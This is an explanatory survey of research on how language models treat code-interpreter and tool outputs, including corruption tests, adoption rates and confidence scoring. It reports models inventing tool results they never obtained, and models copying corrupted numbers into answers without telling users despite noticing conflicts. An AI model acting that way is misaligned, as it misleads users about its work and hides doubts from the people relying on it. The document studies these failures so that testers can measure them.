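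The model's honesty depended mostly on how the failure appeared. None of its responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, compared with 8.1% when the tool returned an empty result and 45.3% when it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". These were lookup tools, but a model is in much the same position when a program runs without errors and prints nothing.

Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "failed" would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the line also makes models reject good results. Anyone who adopts it should test it on working tools and measure unwarranted doubt before and after adding the line.

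In other cases, agents reported tool results without having run any tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. This was largely due to the surrounding software, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. This accounted for 462 of the 469 commercial-model traces in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of traces with this software and in 93.5% with the standard tool-calling interface. Software that pauses generation as soon as the model closes a code block, as in the loop Li and colleagues describe, prevents the model from writing the result itself.

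Better software doesn't stop a model from inventing results when it has no tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test with 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without the tool it needs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an earlier card, reports that on a similar test Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6.

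Newer models seem to be much better at this, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic built its 500-prompt set from cases where Opus 4.6 had failed, so that model looks worse on it than it would on a fresh set. If the earlier test used the same prompts, its comparison has the same flaw.

An auditor can catch many of these cases without a labeling model. The interpreter's log records every run and its output, so a script can flag any trace in which the model quotes an output that is not in the log. The script should search the log rather than the model's text, because a model that invents a result may also write a convincing output block.

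## Testing for unwarranted trust: corrupting results and watching what the model does

An audit of conflicts misses the cases in which a model accepts a wrong number. To measure unwarranted trust, researchers therefore let the tool run, change its output to a wrong number before the model reads it, and check whether that number appears in the final answer.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a model has to work out 37 × 46 and writes a correct one-line program. The interpreter returns 1702, but the surrounding software changes this to 1872 before passing it to the model. The question, the instructions and the code stay the same, so if the model answers 1872, it almost certainly took that number from the corrupted result.

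A full test runs every problem in three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What the accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The real result | How well the model does with a working tool |
| Absent | No result | Fallback accuracy: how often the model is right without the tool's evidence |
| Corrupted | A plausible wrong result | How much damage a wrong result does |

The clean condition also exposes a model that resists corrupted results only because it rejects everything.

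The tester should change only the part of the output that bears on the answer and leave real error messages alone. The changed value must also differ from the right answer after rounding, or a correct answer could count as a mistake. The tester also needs to know whether the corrupted value reached the model. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) planned to corrupt a result in 248 trials, but in 27 of them the agent never called the targeted tool. They excluded those trials, which would otherwise have made the agents look more resistant than they were.

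*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests agents that analyze data tables, lists three causes of a wrong final answer: the agent accepted the first result, it checked the result but got more bad evidence, or it obtained the correct value and still chose the wrong one. A useful log therefore records the change to the output, the evidence the agent saw afterwards, and the answer it adopted. The source tables should stay unaltered, so that a wrong answer can't come from reading bad data correctly.

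Two rates summarize the corrupted condition. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the model's final answer uses the corrupted value. The override rate is the same share, counting only problems that the model solves correctly without the tool. It excludes the other problems because a model that can't calculate a logarithm by hand, for example, has little choice but to rely on the interpreter.

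### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early version of this test with a calculator in 2024. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. They put each equation and the calculator's supposed output in the prompt, and the model answered without calling the calculator itself.

They corrupted the output in three ways. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might show 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a reversed sign) instead of 25. The table gives the share of equations that each model answered correctly:

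| Model | Best result without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did better with a correct calculator than without one, and worse with a broken one. The models often copied the wrong output and invented a justification for it.

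Part of the loss came from a difference in prompts, though. The best results without a calculator used prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, usually with worked examples, while the broken-calculator results used a plainer prompt. When both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 79.7% without a calculator and 46% with a broken one. Gemini-1.5's loss disappeared, as it scored 90.3% without a calculator and 93% with a broken one.

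A short disclaimer recovered much of the remaining loss. It told the model that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%, about what it had reached without a calculator. With the plainer prompt, its accuracy rose from 23% to 53%, but Command-R's fell from 16% to 14%.

Sun and colleagues also tried adding a confidence score, or a checklist that covered the sign, size and digits. Neither was consistently better than the disclaimer. The score wouldn't be available in practice, because they computed it by comparing the displayed answer with the correct one.

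A warning that helps a model catch a broken calculator's errors could also make it distrust a working one. To check for this, Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 corrupted outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each output. GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly without a warning and 86% with the disclaimer. It could often spot a wrong output even when it couldn't produce the right answer.

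Without a warning, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, erred mostly by accepting wrong outputs. Once warned, they became strongly biased towards rejection and turned down many correct outputs. The larger models made the two kinds of mistake at similar rates. Step-by-step reasoning didn't always help either. When it led to a mistake, the model had usually miscopied the equation while checking it and so rejected a correct output.

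### Fourteen models with a corrupted code interpreter

Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic by having models write and run Python. They tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. Each model attempted every problem three times per condition and had to give answers to three decimal places.

After a program ran successfully, the software replaced every number o in its output with a corrupted number o′:

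o′ = s × o × r if d = +1

o′ = s × o ÷ r if d = −1

where r = 1 + p/100

Here p sets the size of the error, d determines whether the number grows or shrinks, and s is +1 to keep the sign or −1 to reverse it. Yang and colleagues spread the four combinations of d and s evenly over the problems, so half of the results had the wrong sign.

One of their problems is to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. Suppose p is 20, so r is 1.2. The model receives about 8.456 if the result is multiplied by r, and about 5.872 if it is divided by r. If the sign is also reversed, the model receives −8.456 or −5.872.

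The test had two levels of corruption. For smaller errors, p ranged from 1 to 100, so the number changed by a factor of at most two. Because p was chosen on a logarithmic scale, about half of these errors were 10% or less. For larger errors, p ranged from 101 to 10,000, so the number changed by a factor of about 2 to 101.

Because the factor stayed the same throughout a problem, rerunning the code would return 8.456 again, and so would a different program that calculated the same logarithm. The model could still discover the fault by printing 1 + 1, which would return 2.4. It could also check the result roughly by hand. 2.5⁸ is about 1,526, so the base-2.5 logarithm of 637.1 has to be less than 8.

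The following table shows six of the models and the average for all 14:

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, smaller errors | Override, smaller errors | Adoption, larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 9.8% |
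| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

On average, the models adopted more than a third of the smaller errors and almost a quarter of the larger ones. The override rate was nearly as high as the adoption rate, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B were almost equally accurate without the tool, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted about 12 times as many of the smaller errors.

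Muse's true rate may be even lower. A rule-based grader found a corrupted number in 87 of Muse's stored outputs across both levels, but only 37 of those outputs contained a separate answer to the user.

The prompts probably raised the adoption rates. The model's instructions were to "use the tool to solve the problem" when it had the interpreter, and to solve the problem itself when it did not. The override rate therefore compares a model told to calculate with one told to delegate. Models in real products get similar instructions, so the finding still matters, but a different prompt could produce quite different rates.

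Adoption rates for code can also be slightly too low, because the denominator included every scheduled run, even those that ended without an answer. A run in which the model never used the interpreter would count as one where it rejected the corrupted result. In a separate set of clean runs, GPT-OSS-20B received no tool result in 52 of 300.

Yang and colleagues tested four of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on 90 questions that required web search, but didn't test them with the code interpreter. The four models adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible false answers they received. This suggests that greater ability doesn't remove the problem, although search differs from running code in that a model often has no way to work out a fact for itself.

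### Word problems and longer tasks

Yang and colleagues also tested seven models on 871 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of the grade-school word problems that uses much larger numbers. The average adoption rate was 21.5% and the override rate 21.4%. The models still differed widely, from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The corruption on GSM-Hard never reversed the sign, so one of the easiest clues that a result was wrong was missing. Even so, GPT-5.4-nano adopted only 27.8% of the wrong results, compared with 60.4% on the plain arithmetic. The context of a word problem may help, since multiplying a number of eggs or tickets by 1.07 usually gives a fraction, which makes no sense as a count. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

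In another set of 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, use it to find a number in a table, and then do a calculation. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results. When the software corrupted both the lookup and the calculation, accuracy fell to about 20% when the fact came from web search and 26% when it came from a second model. The models adopted a little over half of the corrupted calculations they received.

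A low adoption rate doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In a smaller experiment with 100 of the arithmetic problems, Gemma-4-31B could make up to four rounds of tool calls and had to keep each reply short. It adopted the corrupted value on 28 problems, answered 17 correctly, and gave a different wrong number on the other 55. Testers should therefore report fallback accuracy alongside adoption, since rejecting a wrong result only helps if the model has a better answer to replace it.

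### Signs of doubt that didn't change the answer

Models often seemed to detect that something was wrong. With the code interpreter, nearly all of them made more tool calls when the results were corrupted than when they were correct.

For some models, Yang and colleagues could also read the final stretch of reasoning, which they examined only in runs where the model had adopted one of the smaller errors. In most of these runs, the correct value appeared in the reasoning shortly before the model gave the wrong answer. This happened in 73.0% of 355 runs for Qwen3-30B-Think and 64.2% of 173 runs for Qwen3-235B-Think. The reasoning also included a mention of a conflict in 87.9% of the smaller model's runs and 96.0% of the larger model's.

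GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini stated the correct value in less than 1% of the runs with readable reasoning. But OpenAI provides only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the correct value may have appeared in text that the researchers couldn't see.

A language model did the labeling, and it counted any remark about a conflict, even one about rounding or format. Its labels matched the human consensus 87.8% of the time on a sample of web search traces, and it somewhat over-reported conflicts. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the pattern. Also, a mention of the correct value doesn't show that the tested model believed it.

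The models rarely told users about these doubts. Across both levels of corruption, only 119 of the 7,520 final answers that used a corrupted number (1.6%) included a warning about the tool. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 74 of those warnings, and six of the 14 models wrote none.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found something similar in agents that search for information. When Qwen2.5-7B expressed more uncertainty after its first search, it was more likely to fail. So hedged wording is weak evidence that a model will act on its doubts.

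Anyone who counts a model's signs of doubt needs to know how often they appear when nothing is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced faults into multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool reported an error and in 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value.

The second figure overstates how often the agents caught the wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an inserted fault. Some of those reports came from genuine errors in the simulated services, such as failed logins. Compared with that baseline, the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points, about half of the 64.5-point rise from explicit errors.

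### When following a corrupted result is reasonable

It isn't always irrational to adopt a corrupted result, because real interpreters so rarely misreport what the code produced.

Suppose a model's own arithmetic is right 90% of the time, and an interpreter returns a wrong result once in 10,000 runs. In a million problems, the interpreter will be right and the model wrong about 100,000 times, and the reverse will happen about 90 times. If the model knows only that the two answers differ, it should use the interpreter's answer.

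This argument weakens when the model has better evidence than a long calculation by hand. For example, a positive number raised to a power can't be negative, so −8.456 isn't a plausible answer to such a problem, whatever mistakes the model made in its arithmetic. Models did adopt far fewer of the results with a reversed sign. The argument also doesn't justify staying silent about a discrepancy, since a model can defer to the interpreter and still tell the user that its own calculation gave a different number.

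An adoption rate measures the share of wrong results a model would accept, but the experimenters decide how often wrong results occur in the test. A model with a 60% adoption rate could therefore be very reliable in a system where wrong results are rare, but dangerous in one where they are common.

Corrupted results also differ from ordinary errors, which usually begin in the code. A model that rereads its program will find a missing condition, but not a number that was changed after the program ran. Corrupting results therefore tests whether a model checks that a result is plausible, much more than whether it checks its code.

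### Wrong evidence compared with no evidence

Builders need to know whether the model would have done better with no result at all, since a drop from clean to corrupted results is expected. A fair answer requires a matched comparison, but the prompts differed between conditions in the calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues, and the instructions differed in the one by Yang and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt, the available actions and the method of choosing tokens the same in all three conditions. In the absent condition, the agent could still call its tool, but the environment withheld the evidence, so the agent had to finish the task with what it already knew.

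In the matched condition, an agent may use up its steps on calls that return nothing and do worse than if it had been asked the question directly. This condition shows how the same system performs without its evidence, and a separate no-tool prompt shows whether the model can solve the problem unaided.

Most of the experiments used text searches, but a pilot tested Qwen2.5-7B with a calculator on 100 problems from GSM8K. To corrupt the results, the software shifted whole numbers by about 10%, with a minimum of 1, and decimals by at least 0.5. If the model entered the same expression again, it got the same wrong value. It solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator, 52% with no feedback and 14% with corrupted results.

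With only 100 problems, the margins of error are about 7 points either way for the clean and corrupted results and 10 for the absent condition. The differences between conditions are much larger, so their order is reliable for this model. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, and it can't show how a larger model or a full code interpreter would compare.

The three numbers also give a rough idea of when a tool stops being worth having. Suppose the calculator is corrupted on a share q of problems and works on the rest. The model's expected accuracy is

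83(1 − q) + 14q = 83 − 69q,

which equals the 52% it gets without feedback when q = 31/69, or about 45%. Below that share, the model is better off with the unreliable calculator than with none. In general, the break-even share is

(clean − absent) / (clean − corrupted).

The better a model does on its own, the less often a tool can be wrong and still help. For GPT-3.5 with the broken calculator, the same formula gives (98.7 − 85.3) / (98.7 − 22.7), or about 18%. This figure is less exact because the prompts differed.

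### A single wrong result or a lasting fault

The damage also depends on whether the model can get the correct value by trying again. Zhang and colleagues tested this using search on questions that require several facts, scoring answers by how closely their words matched the reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct search results, 22.3 with none, and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong passages. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1.

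Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi corrupted at most one call per trial, so repeating the call returned the true value. They used 31 mathematics problems easy enough to solve mentally. Corrupted results lowered accuracy from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are imprecise because each model had fewer than 30 corrupted trials, but both models made errors that one more call could have fixed.

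The errors they caught show what a good check looks like. In one trial, the tool returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Haiku noted that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions, factored the expression itself, and answered 3 and 8.

A temporary fault makes it harder to tell whether a model noticed anything. In the version of the test that made agents review their work before answering, 11 of 55 agents repeated the corrupted call and received the true value. Some may have suspected an error, while others may have repeated the call out of habit.

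A lasting fault resembles a bug in the model's code more closely, because the same program will print the same wrong number every time. When the model uses a code interpreter, the test should therefore keep the corruption in place across reruns. It should also give the model a sensible way to detect the error, such as a calculation it can check by hand, to show whether the model looks for one.

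## Why models look stubborn in one test and credulous in another

In their audit, Xu and colleagues found models overruling correct code. In the corruption tests, models copied false numbers into their answers. These are different mistakes, so a model can reject many correct results and also accept many wrong ones.

The tests also differ in which cases they count, where the error is, when the model sees the result, which models were tested and what instructions the models were given. Neither team varied these one at a time, so there is only indirect evidence of how much each one matters.

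### How one model can produce both findings

A credulous model can look stubborn in the audit because its figures on which side models followed come only from wrong answers. Suppose that when a model's reasoning disagrees with the code, the model rejects 10% of correct results and accepts 35% of wrong ones. In a corruption test, where every result is wrong, it would adopt 35% of them, about the average for smaller errors in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

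Suppose we audit the same model on 1,000 natural conflicts, where the code is right in 840 and the reasoning in 160. The model wrongly rejects 84 code results and wrongly accepts 56. It therefore sides with its reasoning in 60% of its errors, even though it follows the code in 812 of the 1,000 conflicts.

At these two rates, a model looks stubborn in the audit whenever the code is right in more than 78% of conflicts. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the code was right in conflicts for their models, so the example shows only that counting wrong answers could produce the apparent contradiction.

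### Errors in the code and errors in the computation

Rereading the program can catch natural errors, but not injected ones. In the arithmetic tests, a model that reread its one-line logarithm calculation and found nothing wrong would have more reason to believe the false output.

If models mainly doubt their code, they should be more skeptical when the program is longer and leaves more room for mistakes. Data from Yang and colleagues fit that prediction. When the corrupted number kept its original sign, GPT-5.4-nano adopted 77.1% of the smaller errors in plain arithmetic but only 27.8% in word problems. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 78.9% and 33.4%. Error sizes came from the same range in both tasks, so the task itself must account for much of the difference. But we can't tell from these data how much of the skepticism comes from doubt about the code and how much comes from seeing a fractional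 count, which is a clue that the answer to a word problem is wrong.

### An answer reached before the code runs

The models that Xu and colleagues audited often reason at length before they write code. In the 17-versus-18 case, the model had already reached 18 when the interpreter returned 17. But in the arithmetic tests, the instructions tell the model to use the tool, so it can call the interpreter immediately and see the corrupted number before it has its own answer.

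Older research on factual questions suggests that this difference matters. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages and found that models tended to stick to what they had memorized. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that this happened because the passages were edited clumsily. One such passage called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C.

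Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting false answers. They tested eight models, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without its own supporting passage. When a fluent false passage was the only evidence, the models readily followed it. When they also saw a passage supporting their original answer, they tended to keep that answer. The same models looked stubborn or credulous depending on what else was in the prompt.

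A derivation that ends in 18 may work like the supporting passage, while a bare number from an interpreter has no surrounding text that could expose an error. One result limits this analogy. In most of the runs where Qwen's thinking models adopted a corrupted number, their final reasoning contained the correct value, so having the right answer in the text isn't enough to protect a model. The order may matter, since this reasoning came after the tool's result and the 18 came before it. A tester could check this by comparing runs where a model commits to an answer before seeing a corrupted result with runs where it sees the result first.

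### Different models and different instructions

The two studies had no models in common. The four audited models all started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned to use code through reinforcement learning, while Yang and colleagues tested 14 mostly newer models. Differences between models are large enough to matter, since adoption rates in the arithmetic tests varied more than tenfold.

The Qwen2.5 family isn't inherently stubborn, however. In the calculator pilot by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B did far worse with corrupted results than with no feedback. Either the later training made the audited models more skeptical, or the task and the counting method made them look that way.

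Instructions probably contribute too. SimpleTIR's prompt lets the model choose whether to believe the execution result, whereas the prompt in the arithmetic tests tells it to use the tool to solve the problem. But SimpleTIR's wording can't be the whole explanation, because Tool Ignored cases were common in all four audited models, and the prompts for the other three don't suggest doubting the result. ToRL's and VerlTool's, for instance, only tell the model to combine reasoning with programs.

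### What changes the adoption rate

Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kinds of false information in three ways: as a tool result, as something the user had found, and under a heading that said "Context". The table shows the average adoption rates:

| Source of the false information | Tool result | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
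| Summary by a second model | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code interpreter | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Presentation made a large difference only for calculations, which the models could often do themselves. The models adopted almost none of the user's wrong numbers, but they did use the correct ones. Accuracy was about 97% when the user's number was correct, compared with an average of about 86% when the same models had no number.

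The same models could usually tell good numbers from bad, which suggests that much of their credulity comes from how they behave when they delegate a calculation. The conditions differed in more than the label "tool result", so the invitation to delegate may matter more than those words.

The type of calculation mattered as well. These are the rates for smaller errors across all 14 models:

| Operation | Adoption rate | Override rate |
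|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Remainder | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Power | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Logarithm | 57.1% | 57.7% |

The models relied on the interpreter more for operations that are harder to do by hand. That is usually sensible, but override rates also tended to be higher for those operations. GPT-OSS-120B accepted every corrupted logarithm result, including those for problems it could solve by itself.

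Models were least likely to adopt a wrong result when its sign was reversed. They adopted 14.7% of the errors that reversed the sign, compared with 56.3% of the smaller errors that kept it correct. Gemini-3.7-flash adopted none of the reversed results, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 43.8%.

Larger models usually did better. Qwen3-235B adopted 37.9% of the smaller errors, compared with 52.2% for Qwen3-30B. But the two Gemma models were nearly equal, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than GPT-OSS-20B (58.0% against 54.6%).

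Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, lowered adoption of smaller errors from 52.2% to 39.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 37.9% to 19.2% for Qwen3-235B. With larger errors, it helped only Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-30B's adoption rate rose from 26.8% to 30.9%, which could be chance. Thinking also made both models much better at arithmetic, so they may have resisted more errors because they had better answers of their own, not because they were more suspicious.

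### Conflicts between memory and outside evidence

*ClashEval* (2024) measures both kinds of mistake in a single test by comparing a model's own answer with the answer in a document placed in the prompt. When only the document was right, Claude Opus kept its own wrong answer 4.2% of the time. When only its own answer was right, it switched to the document's wrong one 31.3% of the time. The figures were 4.1% and 60.8% for GPT-4o, and 5.7% and 62.6% for GPT-3.5.

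These models are old, and the evidence was text rather than code, but they were clearly more credulous than stubborn. They were less likely to follow a document when its answer was further from the truth, or when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Confidence may therefore be part of why a model that has worked its way to 18 resists changing its answer.

Whether a model should defer to its tools depends on how well it uses them. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models the same questions twice, once telling them to use only memory and once telling them to use only tools. The two answers conflicted most often in mathematics and science.

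GPT-4o's tool-based and memory-based answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. The tool-based answer alone was right on 7.2% of all questions, almost three times the 2.7% for the memory-based answer alone. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the answers conflicted on 75.4% of questions. The memory-based answer alone was right on 33.4% of all questions and the tool-based answer alone on 5.6%, so QwQ would have done better to be stubborn and keep its memory-based answers. A calculator isn't wrong that often, so QwQ probably called its tools badly.

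Cheng and colleagues also report a "tool bias" and a "memory bias", which they define as how often a model sides with a wrong tool or a wrong memory, but the figures probably measure something else. GPT-4o's values, 41.7% and 41.9%, add up to 83.6%, exactly the share of questions on which it had no conflict. The two values also add up to the no-conflict share for five other models, and the seventh is off by 0.2 points. There is no reason to expect this of rates calculated within conflicts, so the figures don't show that the models were equally prone to both mistakes.

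### Deference to a graph-network tool

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested whether more capable language models judge their tools better. A language model had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects. Its tool was a graph neural network, which classifies items partly by how they are linked, in this case by citations. The language model could query the network for a paper's predicted subject, the strength of its links, and an anomaly score meant to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong.

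A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the network 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 98% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model could make six tool calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made just one, read the predicted subject and never looked at the anomaly score.

Agreement with the network probably rose from 60% to 98% because the smallest model was worse at using the tool, not because it was wisely skeptical. Departing from the network made it less accurate. Agreement barely changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models also all came from one family, and the prompt told them to consult their tools before answering. Added ability didn't make these small models skeptical, but that doesn't contradict the lower adoption rates that Yang and colleagues found for some much larger ones.

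Deferring to the network was a reasonable policy. On papers whose neighbors mostly shared their subject, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71% by following the network and 42% without any graph tool. A version that looked up the subjects of neighboring papers did better, at 81%, and choosing the best available answer for each paper would have given 93%.

That gain was hard to capture. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple rule that used the neighbors' subjects when these mostly agreed and the network's prediction otherwise. The rule raised accuracy on the favorable papers from 71% to 83% but lowered it on the others, and the overall score fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. They estimated that even the best rule using their available warning signs, such as the network's confidence, would recover at most about a third of the possible gain. A model can distrust a tool selectively only if it has information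 that helps it tell good results from bad ones.

### Is it irrational to adopt a corrupted computation?

A model can reasonably accept a corrupted number, because a real interpreter makes far fewer mistakes than the model does in its own arithmetic. How strongly the model should favor the interpreter depends on the two error rates.

Let e be the interpreter's rate of silent errors, say one in 100,000 runs, and m the model's error rate, say one in ten. If the two answers conflict and exactly one is right, the odds that the interpreter is at fault are

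e(1 − m) / (m(1 − e)) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.99999),

or about 1 to 11,000. Even a model that got just one sum in a thousand wrong should favor the interpreter, by about 100 to 1.

The same formula gives a different answer when the code may be wrong. If a model's programs are wrong 20% of the time and its own reasoning 10% of the time, the odds when the two disagree are (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.8), or 2.25 to 1 against the program. If the errors are independent, the model does better to trust whichever source is wrong less often on that kind of problem. It can therefore be right to trust a one-line calculation but doubt a long program, even though both run in the same interpreter.

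The formula also shows that a reversed sign is strong evidence that a result is wrong. Suppose a model mistakes the sign of a product of two positive numbers once in a million times. If the code outputs a negative product, an interpreter fault is then about ten times as likely as a mistake by the model about the sign. A typo in the code is more likely than either, but the model shouldn't use the number in that case too. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 43.8% of sign-reversed results, and the rarity of interpreter faults doesn't justify this.

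The same reasoning shows how much a model can learn by printing 1 + 1. A working interpreter would return 2.4 at most once in 100,000 runs, while one that multiplied every number by 1.2 would return it every time. Seeing 2.4 therefore raises the odds of a fault by a factor of at least 100,000, from 11,000 to 1 against to at least 9 to 1 in favor. This check takes one extra line of code, and the arithmetic tests allowed up to 50 tool calls. A model that sees the check fail isn't justified in still using the corrupted number.

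Whether a model should have warned the user is harder to judge. A model that reported every slip in its own mental arithmetic would attach a warning to about a tenth of its answers, and almost none of those warnings would indicate a real tool fault. But a model should tell the user when it has checked a result and still can't explain the discrepancy. Qwen3-30B-Think never gave a warning when it adopted one of the smaller errors, even though its reasoning usually contained the correct value. Models can give such warnings. Muse-Glimmer-30B warned the user 53.3% of the time when it adopted false search results.

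## Scoring how confident the model is in its own code

To accept good results and question bad ones, a system needs a way to tell them apart while the model is still working, before anyone knows the answer. Xu and colleagues use the token probabilities in the model's code to compute a score from 0 to 1. Their system then prompts the model to trust the execution result if the score is high, or to rethink if it is low.

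### Testing a score

A builder can test any confidence score on problems with known answers by recording the score for each execution result and whether that result was right. The builder should judge the execution result, not the model's final answer. Otherwise, when the model ignores a correct result and answers wrongly, the test will count that result as wrong.

A reliability table groups the results by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were right. This one covers 200 made-up results:

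| Average score | Results | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

(100 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.45) / 200 = 0.24

An ECE of zero would mean that the scores could be read as probabilities. These are 24 points too high on average.

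The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates right results from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right result has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has 128 right results and 72 wrong ones, which makes 9,216 pairs of one right and one wrong result. If all results in a group have the same score, the right result scores higher in 5,168 pairs and ties in 2,800, so the AUROC is (5,168 + 1,400) / 9,216, or about 0.71.

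A confidence score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. If 64% of results were right and every result received a score of 0.64, the ECE would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on calibrating models' stated confidence, recommends reporting both kinds of measure for this reason. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call the problem "bucket collapse".

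AUROC matters more for deciding whether to accept a result, because poor calibration is easier to repair. Replacing the three scores in the table with 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.71. Gros and Devanbu similarly adjust scores with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to labeled examples. Rescaling scores this way can't improve a poor ranking.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. Always predicting the overall share of right results would give 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. The confidence scores in the table do worse, at 0.265, but after the repair they do better, at 0.194. The Brier skill score is the improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the baseline, here about 0.16.

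A test should also report the AUROC for conflicts alone. On easy problems, the model is probably confident in its code and the results are probably right, so a score that only detects easy problems can have a high overall AUROC and still be useless when the model has to choose between two answers.

### The formula for code confidence

For a block of n tokens, let p_i be the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at position i. Xu and colleagues define code confidence as the geometric mean of these probabilities:

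C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Suppose a block has 40 tokens, and the highest probability is 0.995 at 38 positions and 0.30 at the other two. It is easiest to average the logarithms:

ln C = (38 ln 0.995 + 2 ln 0.30) / 40 ≈ −0.065, so C ≈ 0.937

If the same two weak tokens are in a block of 200, with the other 198 at 0.995, then

ln C = (198 ln 0.995 + 2 ln 0.30) / 200 ≈ −0.017, so C ≈ 0.983

The model was equally unsure about two tokens in each block. But with Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.96, the shorter block leads to a rethink prompt and the longer one to a trust prompt.

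Xu and colleagues say that the geometric mean avoids length bias, which is true if confidence is even throughout the block. When every token has a probability of 0.995, the plain product falls from 0.82 for 40 tokens to 0.37 for 200, while the geometric mean stays at 0.995. But a fixed number of weak tokens lowers the geometric mean less in a longer block. If the other tokens stay at 0.995, it takes two tokens at 0.30 to bring the mean below 0.96 in a 40-token block and six in a 200-token block.

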